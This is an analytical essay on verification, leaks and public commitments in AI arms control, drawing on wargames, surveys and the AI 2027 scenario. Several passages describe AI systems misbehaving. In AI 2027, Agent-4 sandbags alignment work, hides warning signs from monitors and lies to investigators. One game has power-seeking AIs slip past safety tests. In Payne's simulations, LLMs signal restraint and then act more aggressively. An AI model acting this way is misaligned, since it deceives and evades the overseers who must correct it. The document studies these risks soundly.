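Observers could make the same mistake about a laboratory that turns inspectors away. Its refusal is weaker evidence of a breakthrough if it keeps many unrelated secrets in the building.

Negotiators have sometimes found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, but dropped the idea when American officials realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty that later banned land-based intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, because battleships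 took years to build and spies and reporters could see them under construction.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and they judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always object that inspectors are spies. The missile talks also succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so the change of leadership may explain their success as much as the sensor does. Vaynman's later work gives politics more weight. New Books Network summarises her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) as arguing that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The trade-off is still a convincing reason for a frightened state to refuse inspection, even if it does not explain every failed negotiation.

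### Opening an AI project to a rival

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when the restricted item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and they expose more when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. AI has both problems. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, so states want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are found throughout the economy. While an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, one who checks what an AI model is for may have to see its algorithms and training data, which are what a thief would want.

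A rival that learned where the leader keeps its computers and backup copies would be more likely to succeed in an attack, but one that learned the leader's methods would have less reason to attack, as it would after reading the leader's published research. A leader that mainly fears an attack might therefore share its methods and keep those locations secret, while one that mainly fears losing the race would guard its methods and could let inspectors count its data centres.

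The rival may not need reassurance. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use themselves. Openness would do little to reassure a rival that was not planning an attack, but it would help that rival's spies.

Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that the other side learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming. This fits fleets better than software, because a laboratory could finish an AI model and hide it. If the leader in the example could do this and keep the benefits of the deal, inspectors would need a 75% chance of catching it while it was developing the model, which is above both ceilings.

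An equivalent of the factory sensor might be a meter at a data centre that reports only whether a training run has exceeded an agreed size. Alternatively, a neutral inspector could see everything but report only whether the leader had complied. Both governments would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and could keep a secret, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its inspectors.

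Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower kind of disclosure, in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, so that rivals could tell it from civilian AI without reading the code. This could reassure a government worried about drones or warships, but it would help less if the government feared that a civilian laboratory was close to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major advances at about the same time and fairly visibly, so their proposal does not have to deal with a large secret lead.

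### Public assurances and secret actions in Intelligence Rising

Without inspections, a rival can judge the leader only by its statements and visible conduct, and in Intelligence Rising the statements were poor evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games, most actors secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly presenting themselves as above board and criticising the unethical behaviour of others. In their example, a Microsoft team signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway.

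American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. An American president in the game could therefore give Beijing a sincere assurance that was false. Companies worked hard to persuade governments that safety mattered. Yet no team in the games the facilitators observed delayed the release of radically transformative AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

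A rival should learn very little from an assurance that cheating leaders give almost as often as honest ones. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is cheating. If every honest leader gives the assurance and 90% of cheating leaders do too, hearing it lowers that estimate only to 47%.

It is less clear whether players discounted assurances in this way, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how often other teams believed them. Some players were too trusting or too busy to check, since thefts late in the game often took them by surprise.

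The rules probably encouraged some of the deceit. Teams can choose secrecy every turn, and nobody has to live with a bad reputation after the session ends. Praising safety in public may also have been a way to gain soft power, a resource the game tracks. Real governments also have secret services and reasons to lie, but they face the same rivals for decades.

Players could have sought better evidence by auditing AI laboratories, but they rarely made audits a priority, perhaps because each team has only two policy actions per turn and an audit scheme would use one of them. The facilitators thought the best chance of a good ending was years of trust-building followed by treaties with rigorous verification, but the few teams that reached an agreement often broke it.

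Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want rules that force companies to disclose their work, even if only to government officials. Disclosure to a company's own government avoids much of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe because it involves no foreign inspectors. It would also let that government check whether its own assurances were true, although the rival would still have to trust what it said.

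### Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise

One player has compared two of the AI Futures Project's sessions they took part in. In one, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious and competent government, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The companies and other governments behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily.

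The player's explanation is that China had little bargaining power. The United States would probably win the race if it refused to pause, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the pause, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control of AI. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

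Openness could not have fixed this, because reassurance works only on a rival that would stop if it felt safe. The Americans kept going because they thought they were winning and saw no danger in it, not because they feared China's intentions. They would have continued even if China had let inspectors into every laboratory and proved that its intentions were good.

The second session also included a false reassurance that nobody intended. The AI systems were seeking power within some ethical constraints. The American laboratories' safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which these systems would have avoided. If a laboratory had published its results in full, it would have reassured everyone about a dangerous system without lying.

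For part of that game, the most advanced model stayed inside the company that built it, and for another part the public could use equally advanced models. Public access made little difference to the outcome. The player thought it might have mattered more if the governments had agreed to pause.

These are one player's recollections of two games, and the games differed in more than who proposed the pause. The AI player draws its goals at random from a set that includes harmless and dangerous ones, so the AI systems may have been more dangerous in the second session. China also had little time, since play began about nine months before superintelligence. One person who hopes to run the scenario again thought China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early on.

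### AI models that announced their next move

None of these exercises recorded each promise alongside the action that followed it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did, using AI models in place of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from its signal. Both sides moved simultaneously and then saw each other's actions.

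The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's and Claude's matched 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's only 50%. Claude's rate differed greatly between mild and severe actions.

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on the escalation scale | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

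Opponents who judged Claude by its small promises would have trusted it just before it broke a large one. Sorting by action exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because even a model that signalled at random would appear to understate its most severe actions. Payne reports that opponents failed to adapt, although they had Claude's earlier moves in memory.

Opponents adapted to GPT-5.2 in a way that should worry anyone hoping to reassure a rival. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and acted accordingly. Opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost every one of those games to the other two models. In games with a deadline, it sometimes escalated sharply near the end, after its opponents had adapted to its restraint. A leader that convinces its rival it will always hold back removes fear as a motive for attack, but may encourage aggression by making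 it look safe.

Some signals proved false only because of simulated accidents, in which a more aggressive action replaced the one a model had chosen. The opponent could not tell when this had happened. In one game GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose one, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne's record of that turn shows a large gap between signal and action, although the model had not lied.

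Human leaders may not behave like these models. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In his own games, no model made a concession, even when losing. People also have advisers, allies and voters who remember broken promises, whereas the models' memories faded by design, except for major betrayals.

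A claim about an AI breakthrough may also take longer to check than a signal about a move on a nuclear escalation ladder. Payne's models signalled what they would do next, and their opponents saw within the same turn whether they had done it. A laboratory that denies having a breakthrough is describing its present capabilities, and its rival may not learn for years whether the denial is true. That delay could make human rivals even slower than the models to notice a deceiver, or it could lead them to distrust everyone from the start.

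## Leaks and pressure from the public

A laboratory can deny having a breakthrough for years, unless one of its own employees contradicts it. A government that announces a breakthrough chooses when to do so and what to reveal, and it can first warn its allies, guard its data centres and prepare an offer to its rival. After a leak, it has to make these preparations within days, while the public reads the documents the leaker chose.

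Leaked news may also be easier to believe because the government did not want it out. In the earlier worked example, a leak raised the rival's belief in a breakthrough far more than silence did, but only because leaks seldom occurred without a breakthrough. A leader that wants to intimidate its rival could stage a leak, and a sincere employee may pass on the most alarming memo without the replies that disputed it.

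Leaders must also answer voters and the rival at the same time. Voters who have just learned of a dangerous system will ask why the government hid it. The obvious answer is that secrecy kept the country ahead of its rival, but the rival will hear that too and may be alarmed. If leaders play the system down to calm the rival, voters have even more reason to ask why it was secret.

### The leak in AI 2027

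The most detailed account of such a leak is a written scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they cite background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation as its basis. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also runs the exercise in which players can leak secrets, but in their introduction they do not trace this leak to any session. The story is therefore the forecasters' guess about how people would behave, rather than a result from a game.

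In the story, OpenBrain uses its best systems to speed up its own AI research. Safety researchers had long warned that this would make progress too fast for people to follow, and OpenBrain cites that danger as a reason not to inform the public. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials inside the secret project, several of them spies. Only ten of the researchers work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The company later sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will leak information.

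Such a purge could make a leak less likely, but the company would lose the people best able to recognise a dangerous system. Suppose each of the ten alignment researchers has a 10% chance of leaking within a year, and each of the other 240 people has a 0.2% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then about 78%, and removing the ten lowers it to 38%.

In September 2027, signs emerge that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. Its predecessor, Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses as a monitor, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal processing also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The human alignment researchers circulate a memo about these findings, and the safety team asks the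 company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October an insider gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which reports in its headline that a secret AI is out of control. The headline overstates the evidence, a set of anomalies that worried the experts. The article also describes Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. Readers learn about several dangers at once, and different readers object to different ones.

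| Group | What it knew before the leak | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Its own officials work inside the project | Sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's leaders |
| Congress | Very little | Sends subpoenas to officials, executives and alignment researchers |
| American public | OpenBrain's claim to have AGI, and a weaker model on public sale | Turns further against AI |
| American allies | Mostly older models, with limited access to Agent-3 for a few | Demand a pause, while European leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AGI |
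| China | The design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, from spies | Spreads propaganda against AI and joins the calls for a pause |

The rival that supposedly made secrecy necessary thus knew the secret, while voters and allies did not. Britain's AI safety institute did not know either. OpenBrain had agreed to show it models before deployment, but the company counted only release to outsiders as deployment.

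China may still have learned something important from the leak, since plans for Agent-4 would not have shown that the finished system was untrustworthy. In the version where OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent knows about the problem with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same one. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say whether DeepCent found out from the newspaper.

The leak can be compared with an earlier announcement in the story. In July, OpenBrain declares that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Investors pour money into new companies, enthusiasts celebrate and sceptics list what the model cannot do. OpenBrain is already unpopular, with 25% of Americans approving of it and 60% disapproving, yet Congress does not intervene until October. A stronger reaction in October is plausible because a frightened employee reveals something the company had kept back, whereas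 in July the company makes the announcement itself and releases a product that people can use. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues chose both reactions, so the story is not evidence that real reactions would differ in this way.

### How the two endings diverge

The tech industry and the intelligence agencies respond to the leak by insisting that AGI is inevitable and that America has to build it first. They aim this argument at Congress, which rejects it, but it would also confirm to Beijing that Washington intends to win.

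The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. Instead it creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives, then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but is now under government oversight. The announcement does not mention the 50 officials who were already inside the project.

Worried researchers tell the committee they want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up the American lead. The story splits here, and each branch begins with a 6–4 vote.

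In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain promises extra safety measures, but these only make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while the country is winning. By the December holidays the economy is booming and the public is optimistic. In 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

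In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fear of the system. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment experts. Isolated copies tell the experts contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down.

Both endings follow the same leak and public anger. They differ because two of ten committee members vote differently, so the story cannot show how much public pressure matters. The leak more clearly changes who takes part in the decision. Before it, the company and a few officials judged the danger in private, and the leadership was inclined to carry on. Afterwards, the worried researchers could argue their case to a committee that included government members, and in one ending outside experts could examine the system.

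Public pressure also fades. In the race ending, two months after the leak, people remember earlier warnings about AI that came to nothing and ignore new ones. Agent-5, the successor, contributes to this by giving politicians good advice and the public good products. If public attention lasts only a few weeks, a government that wants to act on a leak has to make changes that will remain after people stop paying attention, as the committee does in the slowdown ending by bringing in the outside experts.

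The possibility of another leak still affects decisions after the first. In the slowdown ending, the committee must decide in March 2028 which politicians may ask its most advanced model for campaign advice. It gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might expose a less fair arrangement. A committee whose members distrust one another may behave better because any of them can go to the press.

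Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that they are not recommending what they describe and hope it does not happen. The dates are close to their single most likely case, while their median estimate for AGI is somewhat later. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and found it harder to write because they were aiming for a good result.

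### How a rival might read the public's anger

A leak gives a rival evidence of a breakthrough, but the backlash may also give it hope that voters will stop the programme. In the earlier example, the rival's belief is 0.72 after the leak. At that level, an attack averts an average loss of 36 and costs 20, so the rival attacks. If there is a probability h that public pressure halts the programme anyway, the attack averts only 36 × (1 − h), and the rival does better to wait if h is above about 0.44. An attack might also unite the public behind the government, which gives the rival another reason to let the protests continue.

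By this reasoning, a leak that causes an uproar is less dangerous than one the public ignores. This would also explain why, in the story, China's propaganda encourages the uproar.

The slowdown ending shows how the reasoning could fail. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so the president arranges for it to take over most of the computing power of the five American companies behind it. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. By December, Chinese leaders want a mutual slowdown and are considering war if they cannot get one. The two governments reach no agreement because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the available means of verification. A rival that saw only the protests in October would have overestimated h. Public pressure slowed the American programme, but the government compensated by giving OpenBrain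 more computing power, which alarmed China more.

### Elections in Intelligence Rising

Games offer less evidence about leaks than the scenario does. In RAND's committee exercises, all the players are on one side, so nobody has a secret to leak. Intelligence Rising has secrets, and its American elections give public opinion a role.

An election takes place every two turns, which represent four years. The facilitator decides the result by rolling dice, after considering factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that voters in the game cared about AI from the first turn or two, but that it became the deciding issue in only a few of the 43 games, and then near the end. The facilitators attribute this to the technology advancing faster than the public could adapt to it.

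It is hard to tell how much of this the players caused. No team plays the voters, so the public's views are mostly the facilitator's judgment. The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments to catch up with, unless governments act early, and a slow public fits that design. AI's effects are most dramatic in the last turns, when few elections remain that the issue could decide.

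Turn length matters especially for leaks. The backlash in *AI 2027* rises in October and, in one ending, has faded by December. If two turns cover four years, the whole episode would fit inside one turn and might never affect an election, so the rarity of elections decided by AI does not contradict the scenario. A game would need turns of a week or a month to show whether a sudden leak can force a government to act.

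Elections did affect governments in other ways. American teams were often preoccupied with them, and before a vote they sometimes used their actions only to help their own party, leaving few for AI. The facilitators also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to damage trust and existing agreements. They admit that the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and that even American players found it hard to switch parties. More of the games took place in Britain than anywhere else, so these results are better evidence of what the participants expected of American politics than of how American voters behave.

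Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw governments take strong action on safety early in some games and then turn to other goals. They suspect that only a warning shot, meaning an accident bad enough to alarm people, would bring governments' attention back to safety. A leak could do the same without an accident, though past false alarms would make it less convincing.

### Would the public panic?

Officials who want to keep a breakthrough secret can argue that disclosure would cause panic. "Panic" could mean that people do things that make the crisis worse, such as emptying their bank accounts, or that they become angry and demand that the government change its policy. Such demands are uncomfortable for the government, but they are how voters influence it. The public in *AI 2027* reacts almost entirely in the second way. Even at the height of the backlash, only 20% of Americans name AI as the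 country's most important problem.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario concerns an attack rather than a breakthrough. A cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and it turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Smith and colleagues report that players discussed the public's response in two of the four runs. In the first turn, players wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred policy. In the second turn, they asked how people might try to defend themselves against the AI.

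The players disagreed about what to tell the public to do. Some thought the threat justified a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might even destroy machines that the AI could take over. Others answered that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. Neither run settled the question, but players in both agreed that the government needed a plan for its public messages, whatever role it gave civilians.

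These discussions show what officials and analysts fear, but they are not evidence that the public would panic, because nobody played the public and the players had no information about its mood. The players asked for regular tracking of how threatened Americans feel and how they would probably react. The fear also does not apply well to a leaked breakthrough, because a frightened person can smash a delivery robot but can do little about a system in a distant data centre except protest or call a member of Congress. Panic is more likely if the leak suggests an immediate danger to something that people use, such as their bank.

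### Telling people what they can use

Officials in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had a more practical answer to the problem of what to say. Shamir and colleagues report that 15 to 20 senior officials played a national cabinet in each exercise. In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so the cabinet can no longer control the problem by pressuring one company.

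The players judged specific, practical information for the most exposed groups more useful than a broad warning or silence. A hospital that knows which program criminals are attacking can repair or disconnect it. If the hospital hears only that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous, it doesn't know what to repair, and the warning worries many people who are not at risk. Silence leaves the hospital exposed. This is the players' opinion, since nobody tested the three kinds of message on real recipients, but it agrees with a detail in *AI 2027*. When the president and OpenBrain's chief executive announce that they take safety very seriously, nobody is reassured, because some people want AI shut down, others want it to go faster, and a general statement offers neither group what it wants.

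Targeted advice also addresses part of the argument for secrecy. If panic comes from telling millions of people about a threat they can do nothing about, a government can avoid it by warning only the few thousand organisations that can act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a step of this kind when he met with the heads of large banks after the announcement of Claude Mythos.

Officials may also stay silent for a reason that has little to do with panic. In the European exercises, the state had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting the state's own failure and accepting political and economic damage. A government in that position benefits from calling a warning irresponsible, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the public or itself. But the cabinet also depended on the developer for information about the model,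 so a leak from inside the company might help the government even if officials did not want it.

The advice is harder to apply to a breakthrough than to a wave of cyberattacks. A government can say who is exposed to a particular software flaw. If a laboratory has built a system that may do most office work, or that its own researchers distrust, almost everyone is exposed and few have anything they can fix. The government could still tell banks about the hacking ability, health agencies about the biological risk and employers about the jobs at stake. It would need to prepare this advice while the breakthrough was still secret, because after a leak all of these groups will ask for it at once.

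## Public statements made to bind one's own side

After a leak, leaders have to answer to their voters and a rival at the same time, but a leader can also choose to be in that position. A government or company that announces a limit, such as a system it will not deploy or an act it will not tolerate, lets its own public hold it to that promise. It may want this because a rival has little reason to believe a promise that can be broken without consequence. It may also want to restrain people on its own side, since a general or investor will find it harder to argue for crossing a limit that everyone knows about.

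An audience cost is the political price a leader pays at home for backing down from a public commitment.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. His argument has four premises:

1. A crisis takes place in front of each leader's domestic audience.
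2. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down pays a price on top of losing whatever was in dispute, and this price grows as the confrontation goes on.
3. The audience can make the leader pay, for example at an election.
4. The opponent knows all of this.

If the premises hold, a public threat is evidence of resolve, because a leader who expected to back down would avoid making one. A threat can also create resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 20 by giving way and 30 by fighting, and so would give way. If a public threat adds a penalty of 15 for backing down, giving way means losing 35, and the leader would rather fight. An opponent who understands this may concede.

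If the opponent does not concede, the leader fights and takes a loss of 30, when settling before making the threat would have meant a loss of 20. The danger is greatest when both leaders commit themselves before either knows how determined the other is. Fearon concludes that democracies, whose voters can remove a leader, should back down less often than autocracies and signal their intentions more clearly.

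### Tying hands and sinking costs

In a later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon calls this kind of commitment tying hands. The leader loses nothing when making the commitment but is penalised later for breaking it. The alternative is sinking costs, which means spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever the leader does next, so spending it does not make fighting more attractive. It is still evidence of resolve, because a leader who cared little about the dispute would not have spent it.

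An AI company ties its hands when it promises never to release a model, and it sinks a cost when it leaves a finished model unsold for a year. The six-month training halt described earlier as a costly signal was also a sunk cost, because the leader lost the time whether or not anyone believed the signal.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war. A government that thinks a war over AI would be catastrophic might therefore prefer to sink costs.

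### Do people punish broken commitments?

Real crises are a poor test of the theory because leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing tend not to bluff, so nobody sees the punishment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem with survey experiments in which respondents read about a country invading its neighbour. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for an American president who threatened to intervene and then did not than for one who had stayed out from the start. When Tomz asked why, 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another.

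Tomz also found that the penalty increased with the level of escalation. But Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that it increased only when the president backed down after fighting had begun. A show of force beforehand made no detectable difference. This is a problem for Fearon's picture of leaders raising the stakes step by step, and suggests that a government may not bind itself any more tightly by repeating a warning about AI in sterner words.

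Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, asked whether people also punish a president who promises to hold back and then acts. In 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave them different versions of the invasion story. In some versions the president justified the change by citing new information about American interests, which military experts supported.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
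|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will intervene if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will intervene if the attack continues | Intervened | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for abandoning a threat and 12 for breaking a promise of restraint. New information removed both penalties, and a president who cited it when abandoning a threat was more popular than one who had never made a threat.

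That last result probably exaggerates how easily a real president could escape. The respondents read a short story in which nobody disputed the new information. An opposition party would have accused the president of making excuses. The sample was also younger and better educated than the American population.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* tested whether voters are more lenient toward a president from their own party. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump. Respondents had not yet seen him govern, however, and loyalties may have hardened since.

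### Why leaders leave themselves a way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders preferred warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" to threats that named an action and a deadline. Those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public opposed to the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs appeared, the public had been hawkish before the leader said anything.

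The survey and historical findings are compatible. People may dislike an empty threat described in a survey, while real leaders seldom make threats clear enough to be exposed as empty. A defender of Fearon could add that leaders avoid clear threats because bluffing does carry a penalty at home. Snyder and Borghard reply that bluffing would be imprudent even without that penalty, and it is hard to separate these two motives using the historical record.

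They also doubt that authoritarian governments understand audience costs as the theory requires. An American president might feel bound by a pledge that officials in Beijing dismiss as campaign talk, and would then have given up flexibility without gaining credibility.

Shuhei Kurizaki makes a different case against public threats in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In his model, the leader who receives a threat also has a domestic audience, and conceding in public is humiliating. A private threat is less credible, but it can work as well as a public one because the threatened leader can concede without anyone at home noticing. Private talks are supposed to solve the problem that blocks a mutual slowdown in *AI 2027*, where neither government wants to be seen giving in.

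Chinese leaders may have more room to retreat from public commitments than is often assumed. For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed Chinese citizens about an imagined confrontation with Japan over disputed islands. Respondents were more willing to accept a retreat when the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, or appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation. This could make a crisis easier to end, but it also means that a public Chinese commitment on AI may bind Beijing less than it appears to.

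### Two statements about deployment

A government with an advanced AI system might publicly say "we will not deploy this system" or "we will not let a rival deploy first."

A side that says "We will not deploy this system" asks nothing of its rival and can keep the promise by doing nothing. A rival that believes the promise has less to lose by waiting. With the numbers from the earlier attack condition, a rival that would lose 100 from deployment and nothing from an undeployed system would hold off attacking if it thought the promise had more than a 60% chance of being kept.

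But the speaker keeps its promise only while the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of deployment. With a penalty of 12, it keeps its word if deployment is worth 10, but not if a competitor catches up and deployment becomes worth 50. The speaker would also have an excuse, since a report that the rival is close to deploying is the kind of new information that removed the penalty in the survey.

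The word "deploy" leaves another loophole. A speaker that counts only release to outsiders as deployment, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, could keep this promise while using the system for its own research, which may be the use a rival fears most. To reassure, a pledge would have to cover internal use and let someone check compliance.

A side that declares "We will not let a rival deploy first" can keep its word only by deploying earlier, perhaps before its system is safe, or by stopping the rival through force or sabotage. Either way, it must act before the rival is ready to deploy. Suppose it would lose 40 by coming second and 50 by launching an attack that was certain to succeed. Without the statement, it would never attack. If breaking its word adds a loss of 20, it would lose 60 by coming second, and it will attack once it is more than 83% sure that the rival is about to deploy. A mistaken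 intelligence report could then lead it to start a war that it would have avoided by saying nothing.

Trager and Vavreck found that audience costs can be large enough for a president to prefer fighting a war that the country will not win. The figures from Levy and colleagues suggest that voters would hold a speaker more firmly to a threat, the more dangerous statement, than to a promise of restraint. Standing by while a rival deploys resembles abandoning a threat, which drew a penalty of 22 points, whereas deploying after a promise of restraint resembles the case that drew one of 12 points. The comparison is very loose, because the survey was about an invasion and voters may not see an AI launch as similar.

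If two rivals both promise not to let the other deploy first, one of them must eventually back down or fight, whereas both could keep a promise not to deploy. Snyder and Borghard's findings are somewhat reassuring, because a cautious leader would probably say something vaguer, such as that the country will do what it must to keep its lead.

### Broken agreements in Intelligence Rising

Treaties let rivals promise restraint together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in Intelligence Rising often broke the few agreements they made to slow down or jointly develop radically transformative AI.

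After teams reach a treaty, the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. Defecting is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team tries to defect, and it is one with significant AI research resources. Such teams could gain the most from cheating, and their restraint matters most.

This tests promises without audience costs. The teams have signed in public, but they decide in private whether to cheat, and nobody plays the voters who might punish them. The facilitator's question may also give some players the idea of cheating. Real governments and companies would think of it unprompted, but they would worry more about a whistleblower.

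Agreements were also fragile because rivals often began to negotiate only near the end of the game. These talks usually failed to satisfy both sides, and when teams did draft something in haste, defections often led to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Stronger government control of companies did not reliably make agreements hold. In a few games, a state had both nationalised its companies and signed an international agreement, and deception could still undermine the agreement.

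Elections broke commitments more openly. When a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the damage to agreements often came in the following turn, when the new president followed the party's views and abandoned the previous strategy. The break could be sharper late in the game if AI had become a major political issue.

Audience costs do not bind a leader's successor. Voters may punish a leader for breaking a promise, but a successor never made it and may have won by opposing it. A foreign government should therefore trust an American president's pledge less as an election approaches, unless Congress has written the pledge into law. Players on the Chinese team behaved more consistently, which would make China's promises more durable. But the players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones.

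### Anthropic's promise to pause

The closest real commitment to "we will not deploy this system" came from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a promise to pause the development of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

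Anthropic's old promise depended on its own safeguards, while its new position also depends on how close its competitors are. Rivals therefore lose the reassurance when they need it most, because in the race models described earlier, a small gap tempts developers to cut corners.

Anthropic revised its promise openly rather than being caught breaking it. The surveys did not test open revision, but it resembles a president citing new information, and competitors' progress is a plausible reason for a change. A company also faces a mixed audience, since employees and some customers may punish it for dropping a safety pledge, while investors may punish it for keeping one that lets competitors get ahead. Voters have no comparable financial reason to want a president to break a promise. This is one company's experience, but it is a warning to any rival that relies on a voluntary pledge.

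### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a voluntary, one-page document, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

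The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding." Audience costs could make up for the missing enforcement only if the public knew what counted as a breach and learned when one happened. Neither condition is clearly met. The four layers are procedures and don't state a capability level at which a company must stop. The board committee receives the audit reports and is responsible for fixing problems, so a failure might never become public.

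Publicity could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies that covers possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it could examine a company that advertises controls it does not have. Around the time of the signing, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

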